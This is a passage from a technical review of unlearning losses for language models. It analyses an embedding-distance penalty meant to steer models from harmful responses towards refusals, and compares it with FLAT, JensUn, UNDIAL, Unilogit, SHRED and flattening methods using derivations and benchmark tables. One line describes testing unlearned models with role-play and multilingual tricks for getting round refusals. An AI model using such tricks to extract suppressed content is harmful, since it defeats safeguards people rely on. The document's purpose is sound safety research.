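| "sorry" | 0.15 | 0.895 | +0.150 | +0.225 | +0.101 | +0.110 |
| "tree" | 0.05 | 1.000 | +0.050 | +0.075 | +0.039 | +0.039 |

Both likelihood-based losses raise the probability of "rob" the most because it is the most likely alternative. The exact EMD lowers it very slightly, since the transport cost of "rob", 0.201, is just under the average of 0.225. The surrogate still raises it a little because it rewards concentration. The embedding of "rob" lies close to the model's mean, so giving it more probability makes the distribution more compact.

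Because the other tokens share whatever "steal" gives up, "rob" still gains at first under the exact EMD, going from 0.200 to 0.241 after one step of size 5. Only then does it start to fall. A fairer comparison runs each loss until "steal" has dropped to about the same level:

| Loss | Steps | "steal" | "rob" | "sorry" | "tree" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.150 | 0.050 |
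| Gradient ascent | 4 of size 1 | 0.037 | 0.624 | 0.289 | 0.050 |
| Surrogate | 2 of size 5 | 0.036 | 0.131 | 0.771 | 0.062 |
| Exact EMD | 4 of size 5 | 0.035 | 0.044 | 0.871 | 0.049 |

Gradient ascent has replaced a word for one crime with a word for another. Both versions of the distance penalty have made "sorry" the likely opening, and the exact version has nearly eliminated "rob" as well.

Like the lock example, this one assumes the logits can move independently. The example also favours the penalty, because its embeddings place "rob" near "steal" and "sorry" far away. If "sorry" were at 37 degrees and "rob" at 84, the same calculation would favour "rob".

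### The penalty is bounded, but its maximum is nonsense

The exact EMD penalty can't exceed 2 per token and the surrogate can't exceed 4, whereas the gradient ascent objective has no limit. Both penalties also have bounded gradients with respect to the logits.

But the highest-scoring distribution puts all the probability on the token least similar to the harmful one, rather than on a refusal. The exact EMD is a weighted average of costs, so it is greatest when all the probability is on the token with the highest cost. The surrogate is a convex function of the probabilities, so its maximum also puts everything on one token. There it equals twice that token's cost, so the same token maximises both versions. In the example that token is "tree", with a score of 1 against 0.895 for "sorry". In a full vocabulary it could be a fragment of a word in another alphabet. The highest-scoring token is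 determined separately at every position, so a model that maximised the penalty alone would write a string of unrelated tokens.

Fluency must therefore come from the fine-tuning on ordinary instructions. Lu and colleagues similarly credit the combination of the two terms with producing answers that are both safe and meaningful. The fine-tuning term may not need to be very strong. Once "steal" and "rob" are gone and the model gives 0.9 to "sorry" and 0.1 to "tree", the exact penalty pushes their logits apart by only about 0.009 in each direction, because their costs are so close.

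A large penalty weight could still make the penalty dominate training. When Lu and colleagues added harmless prompts containing toxic words, with answers from another model, and then raised the weight, Llama 7B began giving answers that weren't in English. That fits the argument about unrelated tokens, but the same thing happened with NLCL, which doesn't use distance, so distance can't be the whole explanation.

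### Little force where the model is confident

Both versions also weaken when the model is nearly certain of the harmful token. Suppose that token has probability $1 - \varepsilon$. The average cost is then $\varepsilon \bar d$, where $\bar d$ is the average cost of the remaining tokens, and the exact EMD pushes the harmful logit down with a strength of

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon\,\bar d.$$

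For the surrogate, write $m_r$ for the mean embedding of the remaining tokens. The vector $e^* - m$ equals $\varepsilon(e^* - m_r)$, so its squared length already contains $\varepsilon^2$, and the push on the harmful logit has a strength of

$$2(1-\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon^2\,\|e^* - m_r\|^2.$$

The other logits follow the same pattern. Take $\varepsilon = 0.01$, with the remaining probability on one token at right angles to the harmful one. The downward push on the harmful token is then:

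| Loss | Push |
|---|---|
| $-\log(1-q)$ | 0.99 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.01 |
| Exact EMD | 0.0099 |
| Surrogate | 0.0004 |

The exact EMD is about as weak as gradient ascent here. Lu and colleagues train on the surrogate, which is 25 times weaker and so the worse version by this measure.

How much this matters depends on where the model is confident. Many tokens in a harmful response are nearly certain for reasons unrelated to harm, such as being the second half of a long word, and it is fine to leave those alone. It would be a problem if the model were already 99% sure to open a response with "Sure". The setup somewhat reduces this risk because training starts from the base model, which is probably less certain of the harmful responses than the instruction-tuned copy that wrote them. Fine-tuning makes the model more like that copy, so the penalty has to act before the model becomes confident.

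Ren and colleagues met a related difficulty with *EMO*. They warn that training on the distance alone may be slow when a model is still weak, because the cosine cost limits the size of the gradients. They therefore add the ordinary likelihood loss and scale the distance term at each step to match it in size. For harmful responses, the equivalent would be to add a token-level unlikelihood penalty, which is strongest where the surrogate is weakest. Lu and colleagues don't try this combination.

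### The full training loss

Toxicity-avoiding supervised fine-tuning (TA-SFT) mixes both kinds of example in one dataset and draws batches from it at random. If a batch of $B$ examples contains $K$ ordinary ones, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(K) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{EMD}}(B - K).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$ is the ordinary fine-tuning loss. If a batch happens to contain no harmful responses, the penalty is zero for that step.

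Lu and colleagues use batches of 96. With 1,000 harmful responses among 20,000 ordinary examples, a batch contains between four and five harmful responses on average. With only 100, one appears in about every other batch. They chose $\lambda$ by grid search, and the best value rose as harmful responses became scarcer. For Llama 7B it rose from 0.83 with 1,000 responses to 9.0 with 100. Across the four models the increase was between sixfold and elevenfold, which is roughly enough to keep the penalty's total effect constant. Someone with a different mix of data therefore can't assume a published value of $\lambda$ will work.

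The penalty adds little computation. It needs two matrix multiplications and one squared distance per position, and Lu and colleagues measured training steps 1–2% longer than in plain fine-tuning.

Training uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and learns small corrections to some of them, here only in two parts of the attention layers. The token embeddings therefore stay fixed. If training could move them, the model could lower its loss by shifting the vector for "steal" away from its neighbours, without usefully changing what it writes. Training that updates all of a model's weights should therefore compute the cost from a frozen copy of the embeddings, as *EMO* does.

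The EMD penalty is a sum over positions, so unlike a literal NLCL, it also doesn't vanish on long responses. EMD therefore differs from NLCL both in using token similarity and in treating a response token by token rather than as a whole. If EMD does better, the similarity measure may not be the reason. A token-level unlikelihood penalty would be a cleaner control, but Lu and colleagues don't include one.

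### Do token embeddings carry enough meaning?

Everything that separates this penalty from a likelihood-based loss depends on differences between the costs. To see this, suppose that the embeddings carried no information, so that all tokens were at right angles to one another. Every token other than the harmful one would then cost 1, and the exact EMD would reduce to

$$\text{EMD} = 1 - q,$$

where $q$ is the probability of the harmful token. This is a likelihood-based loss, and its gradient points in the same direction as that of gradient ascent.

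The surrogate would do worse. It would become

$$\|e^* - m\|^2 = (1 - q)^2 + \sum_{x \ne y^*} Q(x)^2,$$

and the sum of squares rewards a model for putting the remaining probability on a single alternative. Return to the lock example, with "Use" at 0.665, "Take" at 0.245 and "Sorry" at 0.090. Gradient ascent raises the logit of "Take" 2.7 times as fast as that of "Sorry". The surrogate with uninformative embeddings would raise it 4.4 times as fast. So the penalty that Lu and colleagues use needs good embeddings just to match gradient ascent on this point.

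In *EMO*, Ren and colleagues give a reason to expect the distances between token vectors to be useful. They use the vectors in the model's output layer, which the model compares with its internal state to compute each token's logit. Pre-training pulls a token's vector towards the internal states that precede the token. Tokens that can follow the same texts, such as "glad" and "happy", should therefore end up with similar vectors, while "cat" and "galaxy" should not. Lu and colleagues refer only to "raw" token embeddings, but the Llama and Mistral models they test have separate tables for reading and predicting tokens. The argument from *EMO* applies directly only to the table used for prediction.

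The argument also shows a weakness, because tokens that are interchangeable in a text may not have similar meanings, let alone be similarly harmful. "Legal" and "illegal" fit into many of the same sentences, and "Sure" and "Sorry" both open replies. If the vectors for "Sure" and "Sorry" are close for that reason, a penalty on a harmful response that starts with "Sure" will tend to make "Sorry" less likely too, which is undesirable because "Sorry" often begins a refusal.

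Single tokens are also a crude unit for harm. Much of a harmful response consists of word fragments, punctuation, and words like "the" and "with", and the penalty pushes the model away from these tokens and similar ones. Likelihood-based losses also push the model away from these tokens, but don't extend the effect to similar ones.

Lu and colleagues believe the penalty succeeds with few harmful examples because its similarity measure makes it also act on tokens with similar meanings. Elsewhere they say more cautiously that nearby tokens might share a toxic meaning "if the embeddings are useful". They do not report repeating the training with the embeddings shuffled among the tokens, which would test this explanation directly by keeping the loss but removing the link between embeddings and meaning.

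### The same geometry used to keep a model in place

Na, Na and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence on token embeddings in *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment*. They use the EMD, also called the Wasserstein distance, for the opposite purpose, which is to stop a model from drifting. They work with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to write responses that a separate reward model scores highly. To keep the model from producing strange text that scores well, developers subtract from the score a penalty for moving away from a frozen reference model. This penalty is normally the KL divergence, with the current model as the first argument.

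The KL divergence compares probabilities token by token. If the reference model favours "cat", it can penalise a switch to "kitten" as much as a switch to "table". Wasserstein Policy Regularization replaces the KL term with a penalty based on how far probability must move between token embeddings, so a switch to "kitten" incurs only a small penalty.

Here both distributions spread over many tokens, so the one-hot shortcut isn't available and the transport problem is real. Na and colleagues make it manageable by adding a term that favours spread-out plans. With the cost matrix $C$ and a constant $\mu$ that controls the smoothing, the best plan then has the form

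$$\gamma = \text{diag}(u)\; e^{-\mu C}\; \text{diag}(v),$$

where the exponential applies to each entry of $C$ separately. The Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm finds the vectors $u$ and $v$ by rescaling the rows to match one distribution, then the columns to match the other, and repeating. From $u$ the method derives a penalty for each token, which it subtracts from the reward when the model writes that token.

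The method uses two shortcuts to reduce computation and memory. It stores distances only from each token to its 512 nearest neighbours and treats all others as infinitely far away. It also considers only the 128 likeliest tokens from each model, plus the token that was written, and groups the rest together. Training steps took 2.5% longer than with KL. Peak memory on one graphics processor rose from 64 to 79 gigabytes, mostly because of the table of distances.

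For the main tests, they trained models to summarise Reddit posts or to hold helpful dialogues, and asked GPT-4o to choose between pairs of responses. Each comparison used 50 prompts, drawn five times. The table gives the share of comparisons won:

| Model and task | KL against the starting model | Wasserstein against the starting model | Wasserstein against KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, summaries | 0.848 | 0.924 | 0.608 |
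| Gemma 2B, dialogue | 0.828 | 0.852 | 0.616 |
| Gemma 7B, summaries | 0.912 | 0.924 | 0.532 |
| Qwen1.5 1.8B, dialogue | 0.716 | 0.752 | 0.560 |

The Wasserstein version wins every comparison, but its lead is clear only for the smallest Gemma model. With 250 judgements, a win rate of 0.532 is only about one standard error above 0.5, the rate expected by chance. On programming problems, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 8.79% on the first attempt with the Wasserstein penalty and 8.32% with KL. None of these tests measures harm, since even the dialogue judge was asked only which response was more helpful.

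Na and colleagues also checked whether the penalty reflects meaning, in which case it should be low when texts are similar. They compared responses from the trained model and the reference using BERTScore, which rates the similarity of two texts using a separate language model. For summaries, the correlation between similarity and the negative of the penalty was 0.22 with Wasserstein and 0.17 with KL. For dialogue, it was 0.17 with Wasserstein and 0.02 with KL. Token embeddings therefore add some information about meaning, but even the higher correlations are weak. In training, the Wasserstein and KL penalties mostly rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.92.

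Na and colleagues found that cosine distance did about as well as straight-line distance, their default. The win rates against KL were 0.644 for cosine and 0.608 for straight-line, with overlapping margins of error. This mildly supports the use of cosine distance by Lu and colleagues. When Na and colleagues trained the smaller Gemma model using embeddings from the larger one, the win rate against KL fell from 0.608 to 0.556. They conjecture that a model's own embeddings suit it best. Lu and colleagues also use the embeddings of the model they are training.

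These results carry over only in part to a penalty that pushes a model away from harmful responses. Wasserstein Policy Regularization uses embeddings to identify a token's 512 nearest neighbours and ignores the distances to all other tokens. In Lu and colleagues' penalty, this local information determines whether "rob" becomes less likely along with "steal". But their penalty also ranks the tokens that are far from "steal", and those distances determine whether the freed probability favours "sorry" or "tree". The regularisation experiments don't test that ranking. Lu and colleagues don't report which tokens gain probability in their own models either, so any account of how suppressing a harmful token leads to a safe answer is still an inference.

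## Which other distances between distributions have been used, and what do they change?

An unlearning loss can push the model's next-token distribution away from a bad one, as the EMD penalty does. It can also pull the distribution towards a chosen target, or flatten it so that no token stands out. Researchers have tried all three with distances that ignore what tokens mean. They tested on facts or memorised text, so none of the results below is about harmful responses.

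### Bounded divergences

Most of the alternatives are f-divergences, which compare two distributions through the ratio of the probabilities they give to each token. For a convex function $f$ with $f(1) = 0$,

$$D_f(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{x \in V} Q(x)\, f\!\left(\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\right).$$

Choosing $f(u) = u \log u$ gives the KL divergence, which has no upper limit. Choosing $f(u) = \tfrac12|u - 1|$ gives total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions, which can't exceed 1. The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is also an f-divergence. It measures how far each distribution is from their average, $M = \tfrac12(P + Q)$:

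$$\text{JSD}(P \,\|\, Q) = \tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}(Q \,\|\, M).$$

It gives the same value in either order and can't exceed log 2, or about 0.69.

When $P$ is one-hot, as it is in most unlearning data, the ratio is zero for every token but the recorded one. With $q$ for the model's probability of that token, the sum collapses to

$$D_f = q\, f(1/q) + (1 - q)\, f(0).$$

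So whichever $f$ a developer picks, the result depends on $q$ alone:

| Divergence | Value when $P$ is one-hot |
|---|---|
| KL | $-\log q$ |
| Total variation | $1 - q$ |
| JSD | $\log 2 + \tfrac12\left[q \log q - (1+q)\log(1+q)\right]$ |

These are all likelihood-based losses, so using any of them to push a model away from "Use" would favour "Take" over "Sorry", as gradient ascent does. Total variation equals $1 - q$, which is also what the EMD penalty reduces to when the embeddings carry no information.

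A bounded divergence can therefore make training more stable, but it can't shift probability toward a refusal without information about the other tokens. The EMD penalty gets this information from embeddings, and most of the methods below get it from a second distribution or a target answer.

### Pushing away from the original model

*Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) uses a "mismatch" loss that pushes the model's output distribution on the forget set away from that of the frozen original model. It also uses a forget loss, which makes recorded answers unlikely, and a retain loss, and it trains only selected layers. The mismatch loss is included because a model can lose confidence in one answer while the rest of its distribution barely changes. Storing the weights at lower precision may then bring the answer back.

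This comparison covers every token but contains no information about which ones are bad. The two models are identical at the start of training, so a smooth divergence between them has zero gradient, and the forget loss has to make the first change. If the divergence is $\mathrm{KL}(Q_0 \,\|\, Q)$, where $Q_0$ is the original model and $Q$ is the model being trained, increasing it changes each logit at a rate of $Q(x) - Q_0(x)$, so any token that has already gained probability gains more. For example, if the forget loss had begun to replace "Use" with "Take", the mismatch loss would speed up that replacement.

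### FLAT: two answers and an f-divergence

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Unlearning via Loss Adjustment with only Forget Data*, propose a method called FLAT. It pairs each question in the forget set with a template answer, such as "I don't know" or something irrelevant. The aim is to maximise an f-divergence between the distribution of template answers, $A$, and the distribution of answers to forget, $B$. FLAT starts from the variational form of that divergence,

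$$D_f(A \,\|\, B) = \sup_g \left\{ \mathbb{E}_{A}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{B}[f^*(g)] \right\}, \qquad f^*(u) = \sup_t \{ut - f(t)\},$$

where $g$ can be any function that assigns a score to an answer. The best $g$ scores answers typical of $A$ highly and answers typical of $B$ poorly.

FLAT uses the language model to produce the scores. Write $\bar P(y)$ for the average probability that the model gives to the tokens of an answer $y$, with $y_e$ for the template answer and $y_f$ for the one to forget. The loss, which *GUARD* (2025), a paper on unlearning at generation time, restates in the same form, is

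$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FLAT}} = -g^*\big(\bar P(y_e)\big) + f^*\big(g^*(\bar P(y_f))\big),$$

with a fixed function $g^*$ for each choice of $f$. For total variation this becomes $\tfrac12 \tanh \bar P(y_f) - \tfrac12 \tanh \bar P(y_e)$.

This loss depends only on the average probabilities of two recorded answers, and training raises one and lowers the other. Despite its derivation, it doesn't compare whole next-token distributions. It isn't really the divergence between $A$ and $B$ either. Those distributions describe the data, which training can't change, and the best $g$ would depend on their ratio, whereas FLAT applies a fixed function to one probability at a time. The choice of $f$ controls the weight on each answer. With KL, for example, the weight on the template answer is always 1, while the weight on the other answer falls from 1 to 0.37 as its average probability falls from 1 to 0.

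Regardless of the theory, FLAT's loss has the practical advantages of being bounded and needing neither a frozen copy of the model nor a retain set. In one test, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-2.7B on a Harry Potter book and then tried to make it forget the text. They measured how closely each model's continuations matched the book, and reported the gap from a model that had never trained on it. The gap was 1.53 before unlearning, 1.26 with NPO and 1.32 with the KL version of FLAT, which closed only about a seventh of it. NPO harmed prediction of general text more, raising perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) from 15.6 to 19.7, compared with 15.5 for FLAT.

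The choice of $f$ mattered much more on MUSE-News, a benchmark that asks a model to forget some BBC articles and keep others. These are its scores for question answering about the articles:

| Model | Articles to forget | Articles to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.9 | 55.2 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 33.1 | 55.0 |
| FLAT, total variation | 13.6 | 31.8 |
| FLAT, JSD | 36.2 | 38.5 |
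| FLAT, KL | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| FLAT, Pearson | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| NPO with fine-tuning on the retain set | 54.6 | 40.5 |

The KL version, the best of the four on Harry Potter, collapsed on everything the benchmark measures. The balance between learning and forgetting doesn't easily explain this, because KL puts more weight on learning the template answer and the Pearson divergence puts more on forgetting, yet both versions collapsed. Anyone who wanted to use FLAT on harmful responses would have to test the divergences again.

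### JensUn: pulling towards a fixed refusal

JensUn, from Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, minimises a divergence instead of maximising one. For each forget question $x$ it builds a target $y^*$ by repeating "No idea" until it is as long as the original answer. The forget loss is the JSD between the model's next-token distribution and a one-hot distribution $\delta$ on the target token:

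$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(x,y)} \sum_{t} \text{JSD}\big(Q_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y^*_{<t}) \,\|\, \delta_{y^*_t}\big).$$

The retain loss is the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) between the current and original models on ordinary answers. The forget loss again depends on the probability of a single token, because its target is one-hot. But here training raises that token's probability, so the loss specifies where the probability should go.

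The obvious objection is that KL to the same target would do this too, since it is just ordinary fine-tuning on "No idea". Singh and colleagues answer with a calculation of gradients. If the model gives the target token a probability $q$, the absolute values of the gradient over all logits add up to

$$2(1 - q) \;\text{ for KL}, \qquad q(1 - q)\log\frac{1 + q}{q} \;\text{ for JSD}.$$

| Probability of the target token | KL | JSD |
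|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.998 | 0.007 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.216 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.275 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.007 |

The gradients of KL and JSD are both bounded, but they differ at the start of training, when a refusal is very unlikely. KL's gradient is then nearly at its maximum, and the retain loss can't counteract it because its own gradient is zero until the model moves from its original state. Singh and colleagues blame the resulting early damage for a drop in response quality that later training doesn't repair. JSD's gradient starts small and grows along with that of the retain loss.

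Small early updates could also be a weakness, because a model that assigned the refusal almost no probability would hardly learn it. Similarly, the EMD surrogate does little to unlearn a harmful token when the model is nearly certain of it.

Singh and colleagues tested JensUn on 100 questions to forget from five historical topics, including the Salem witch trials and the Challenger disaster. They rephrased each question many times and counted a fact as forgotten only if the model failed on every version. For some versions they first showed the model three answered questions from the retain set, which encourages it to answer. They also had a language model compare each unlearned model's responses to ordinary prompts with the original's, where a win rate of 0.5 means no loss of quality. These are the results for Llama 3.2 3B:

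| Method | Facts to forget still known | Facts to keep still known | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76% | 60.1% | 0.50 |
| Gradient ascent + fine-tuning on the retain set | 2% | 46.8% | 0.22 |
| NPO | 6% | 44.8% | 0.27 |
| KL | 1% | 51.3% | 0.36 |
| JensUn | 0% | 56.0% | 0.48 |

On RWKU, a harder benchmark, the forget set consists of paragraphs about ten famous people. After unlearning with JensUn, the model could still answer 6.1% of the questions, compared with 50.4% after NPO. With twenty people and the same settings, the share for JensUn rose to 16.9%.

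Its largest advantage appeared after further training. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned the unlearned models on either unrelated data or the retain set, neither of which contains the forgotten facts. The table shows the percentage of those facts each model recalled before and after this fine-tuning. The RMU method disrupts a model's internal representations of the forgotten subject.

| Method | Unlearning steps | Before | After unrelated data | After the retain set |
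|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 400 | 2 | 43 | 51 |
| RMU | 400 | 11 | 14 | 23 |
| JensUn | 200 | 0 | 3 | 23 |
| JensUn | 400 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The length of training matters, because after 200 steps JensUn was no better than RMU against the retain set. Even so, the gap between JSD and KL is striking, because a KL loss and a JSD loss towards the same refusal have the same minimum. The divergence must therefore affect durability through the path that training takes to that minimum. A plausible reason is that the KL model changed more than it needed to, and further training undid some of those changes. In a tougher test, Singh and colleagues retrained a JensUn model on the forgotten facts from two of the five topics. Its accuracy on the facts from the other three was 5% after 200 steps and 15% after 1,000.

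### JensUn++ and unseen wordings

The worst-case test counts any answer that omits the fact as a success. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), an overlapping team, looked at what JensUn models write instead. On forget questions, 77% of one model's answers were gibberish. A typical one opened with "No", the first word of the refusal, and continued with text about the band No Doubt.

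JensUn++, the new version of JensUn, keeps the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) but changes most of the rest of the method. Its target is a natural refusal, taken from the model's own replies to questions about things that don't exist and prefixed with "Unfortunately". The first token gets half of the total weight, because an early mistake leads the model into text that doesn't appear in training.

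JensUn++ also trains the model to switch to a refusal partway through an answer. In the lock example, it might take the first two tokens of the recorded answer, "Use a", and attach the refusal to them. The target is "Unfortunately" at the start, after "Use", and after "Use a", and then the rest of the refusal follows. The EMD penalty also trains at positions inside a harmful response, but it only pushes the model away from the recorded continuation. JensUn++ trains the model to write a refusal instead, which would be useful for harmful responses if the method carries over to them.

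The last change to the loss multiplies the forget term by

$$\alpha = \frac{\|g_{\text{retain}}\|}{\|g_{\text{forget}}\| + 10^{-5}},$$

where each $g$ is a gradient with respect to the logits, so that the two terms pull with similar strength. Peleg and colleagues add this because, early in training, the gradient of the forget loss dominates. That sits awkwardly with the case for JensUn, which was that JSD balances the two gradients without help. JSD may well be better balanced than KL, but evidently not well enough.

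To test unseen wordings, Peleg and colleagues built a dataset called SUITE from four topics with 25 facts each. Direct questions name the topic and ask for the fact, while reverse questions give the fact and ask for the topic. Indirect questions, which appear only in the evaluation, avoid the name, for example by referring to "the disaster of January 1986". One language model wrote the training paraphrases and another wrote those for evaluation.

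They first trained models on direct questions about the Challenger disaster only, then repeated the training with reverse questions included. They also gave the second run more varied retain examples, including questions that use the word "Challenger" in another sense. The table gives the percentage of facts that the models still revealed:

| Method | Trained on direct questions: asked directly | Trained on direct questions: any wording | Trained on SUITE: any wording |
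|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 16 | 96 | 12 |
| RMU | 4 | 100 | 100 |
| JensUn | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| JensUn++ | 0 | 4 | 0 |

With 25 facts, each is worth four points, so JensUn and JensUn++ differ by at most two facts. The difference between the refusal-based methods and NPO is much larger. Most of NPO's failures came from reverse questions, and better training data removed most of those failures. A poor result on new wordings may therefore be due to a narrow forget set as much as to a poor loss function.

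The stricter comparison made Llama 3.2 3B forget all four topics one after another, and added questions in French and Spanish, role-play and other tricks for getting round a refusal:

| Method | Facts revealed, any wording | Gibberish on forget questions | Facts to keep still known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96% | 0.4% | 53.2% |
| NPO | 29% | 25.3% | 43.3% |
| JensUn | 16% | 77.2% | 50.0% |
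| JensUn++ | 3% | 0.0% | 51.6% |

The tricks added at most two points for any method. JensUn++ did lose some knowledge close to the forgotten topics. For example, its accuracy on other facts about the space shuttle Challenger fell from 44.0% to 38.7%, while NPO's fell to 24.0%. These results support using a written target, since the worst gibberish came from losses that don't specify an answer or from a refusal that the model didn't finish.

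### Editing the model's own distribution

A target distribution doesn't have to come from a written answer. UNDIAL, which Dong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *UNDIAL*, introduced, takes the frozen original model's logits $z^0$ at each position, subtracts a constant $\gamma$ from the logit of the recorded token $y_t$, and trains the model towards the result:

$$\tilde P = \text{softmax}\big(z^0 - \gamma\, \mathbf{1}_{y_t}\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \sum_{x \in V} \tilde P(x) \log Q_\theta(x).$$

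Since $\tilde P$ doesn't change during training, minimising this loss is the same as minimising the KL divergence from $\tilde P$ to the model.

With $\gamma = 3$, the target in the lock example is 0.090 for "Use", 0.665 for "Take" and 0.245 for "Sorry". Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the subtraction encourages the second most likely token. That works for a memorised telephone number, where the second most likely token is just a wrong digit, but after a toxic prompt it may be as harmful as the first. The fixed target still improves on gradient ascent because it keeps "Take" and "Sorry" in their original ratio of 2.7 to 1, whereas four steps of gradient ascent widened the ratio to 11 to 1.

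A fixed target also gives training somewhere to stop. Dong and colleagues used GPT-Neo 125M and passages that it had memorised, and measured how many three-token sequences from the passages it still reproduced. They rated its other text with MAUVE, a measure of how closely generated text resembles human text:

| Method | Setting | Memorised sequences | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0.202 | 0.718 |
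| NPO | milder | 0.114 | 0.685 |
| NPO | stronger | 0.038 | 0.026 |
| UNDIAL | $\gamma = 3$ | 0.111 | 0.674 |
| UNDIAL | $\gamma = 10$ | 0.019 | 0.450 |
| UNDIAL | $\gamma = 30$ | 0.013 | 0.437 |

NPO and UNDIAL perform about equally at mild settings. NPO deteriorates sharply at stronger ones, while tripling $\gamma$ from 10 to 30 hardly affects UNDIAL. But UNDIAL raised perplexity from 17 to 66 with $\gamma = 10$. A variant that edits only nouns and named entities gave a better trade-off, which supports the idea that penalising words like "the" is wasteful.

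Vasilev, Herold and colleagues (2025), in *Unilogit*, remove the need to choose $\gamma$. Their method sets the recorded token's logit so that its probability in the target is exactly $u = 1/|V|$, as if the model had no information about it:

$$\tilde z_{y_t} = \log\left(\frac{1}{|V| - 1}\sum_{x \ne y_t} e^{z_x}\right).$$

All the other logits stay unchanged. Unilogit also builds its target from the current model at every step, on the grounds that the model should be getting closer to one that never saw the data. It then minimises the reverse KL divergence, with the model's distribution first and the target second.

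This looks like a comparison between whole distributions, but the target is an edited copy of the model, and the edit leaves the other tokens in the same proportions. Most of the divergence therefore cancels. With $q$ for the recorded token's current probability,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(Q \,\|\, \tilde P) = q \log\frac{q}{u} + (1 - q)\log\frac{1 - q}{1 - u}.$$

Only $q$ is left, so Unilogit's forget loss is another likelihood-based loss. Its gradient with respect to the logits is that of gradient ascent times a weight,

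$$q \log \frac{q(1-u)}{u(1-q)},$$

which reaches zero when $q$ has fallen to $u$. In the lock example, with small steps and independent logits, the model would pass through the same distributions as under gradient ascent and simply stop in time. If "Take" pulls ahead of "Sorry" on the way, the next target copies that lead. UNDIAL's frozen target would pull the two back to their original ratio.

Vasilev and colleagues report that Unilogit achieved better trade-offs than UNDIAL and NPO on MUSE-News, RWKU and a private set of eBay listings. In their ablations on MUSE-News, reverse KL beat forward KL, and targets from the current model beat targets from the original. Updating the target seems to help with facts, even though it removes a safeguard that would be useful against near-synonyms. They also note that gradient ascent came close to Unilogit on RWKU until it collapsed, as one would expect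 from their shared direction.

### Choosing which tokens to demote

SHRED (Hu, Rostami and colleagues, 2026) edits the target distribution at only some positions of a forget example, whereas UNDIAL and Unilogit normally edit it at every position. SHRED runs the original model over each forget example and picks out the recorded tokens with the lowest probabilities, which tend to be names, dates and other specific content. At those positions, the target gives the recorded token zero probability. At the remaining positions, the target is the original model's distribution, so the forget examples also serve as a retain set.

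A wider version, for cases where paraphrases must also be removed, deletes the recorded token and the smallest group of most likely tokens that together hold 90% of the probability. In the lock example, "Use" and "Take" add up to 0.91, so it deletes both and "Sorry" gets all the probability. It removes the near-synonym only because it is likely, without measuring meaning. But if the model already had a fair chance of refusing, "Sorry" could be among the most likely tokens and would be deleted too.

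SHRED measures the KL divergence from the target to the model over only the $K$ most likely tokens, to save memory. As published, the method selects these tokens after deleting the unwanted ones, then rescales both distributions to cover only the selected tokens. This makes the two distributions identical at every position at the start of training, so the loss and its gradient would both be zero. The code presumably keeps the deleted tokens in the comparison, and any reimplementation should do the same.

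Hu and colleagues compared SHRED with methods that had access to a retain set. On TOFU's questions about invented authors, the model after SHRED gave the forgotten answers an average probability of 0.055 and had a general usefulness score of 0.637, compared with 0.294 and 0.557 for NPO. SHRED also came close to the retrained model's score for reproducing forgotten news articles (0.202 against 0.208), but its knowledge of the articles it was supposed to keep dropped to 0.389, compared with 0.550 for the retrained model. On RWKU, a cross-entropy baseline with a retain set did slightly better on both forgetting and usefulness. They don't list UNDIAL, the most similar method, among their baselines, so their main comparison doesn't show how much selecting tokens contributes.

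SHRED's selection rule seems a poor fit for harmful responses that a model wrote itself. The rule targets improbable tokens, which often carry specific information, such as an unusual name, but there is no reason for them to be the harmful ones. A harmful response may open with "Sure", to which the model gives a high probability, and SHRED would then train the model to keep that opening.

Distribution preference optimization (DiPO) builds two edited copies instead of one. It amplifies the model's high-confidence logits in one copy and suppresses them in the other, then trains the model to prefer the suppressed version on the forget set. This in effect restores the preferred option that NPO leaves out, and nobody has to write it. Because the edit covers several leading tokens, it can suppress "Take" as well as "Use". Like SHRED's wider version, it also risks suppressing a token that could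 start a refusal.

### Flattening the distribution

Flattening pulls the model towards the uniform distribution $U$, in which every token has a probability of $1/|V|$. The KL divergence from the model to $U$ is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(Q \,\|\, U) = \log |V| - H(Q), \qquad H(Q) = -\sum_{x \in V} Q(x)\log Q(x),$$

so minimising it is the same as maximising the entropy $H$. *Constrained Entropic Unlearning* (2025) avoids computing the entropy. Its method, known as PDU, works directly on the logits, using only their maximum and their mean, and its loss is zero only when all logits are equal. The simplest function with these properties is

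$$\max_x z_x - \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{x \in V} z_x.$$

This function lowers the leading logit and raises all the others by the same small amount, whereas gradient ascent favours the most likely of the others. In the lock example, it would lower "Use" to the level of "Take", then lower both. Its gradient also stays strong as the distribution approaches uniform, which *Constrained Entropic Unlearning* gives as an advantage over ordinary entropy maximisation.

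The drawback is that flattening does not favor "Sorry" over any other token. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a fully flat distribution gives "Sorry" a probability of about 0.003%, and the model writes random tokens. When Peleg and colleagues included PDU in their comparison on four topics, the resulting model still revealed 35% of the facts in at least one wording, and 80% of its answers to forget questions were gibberish. Its responses to ordinary prompts remained good, so the damage was mostly limited to the forgotten topics.

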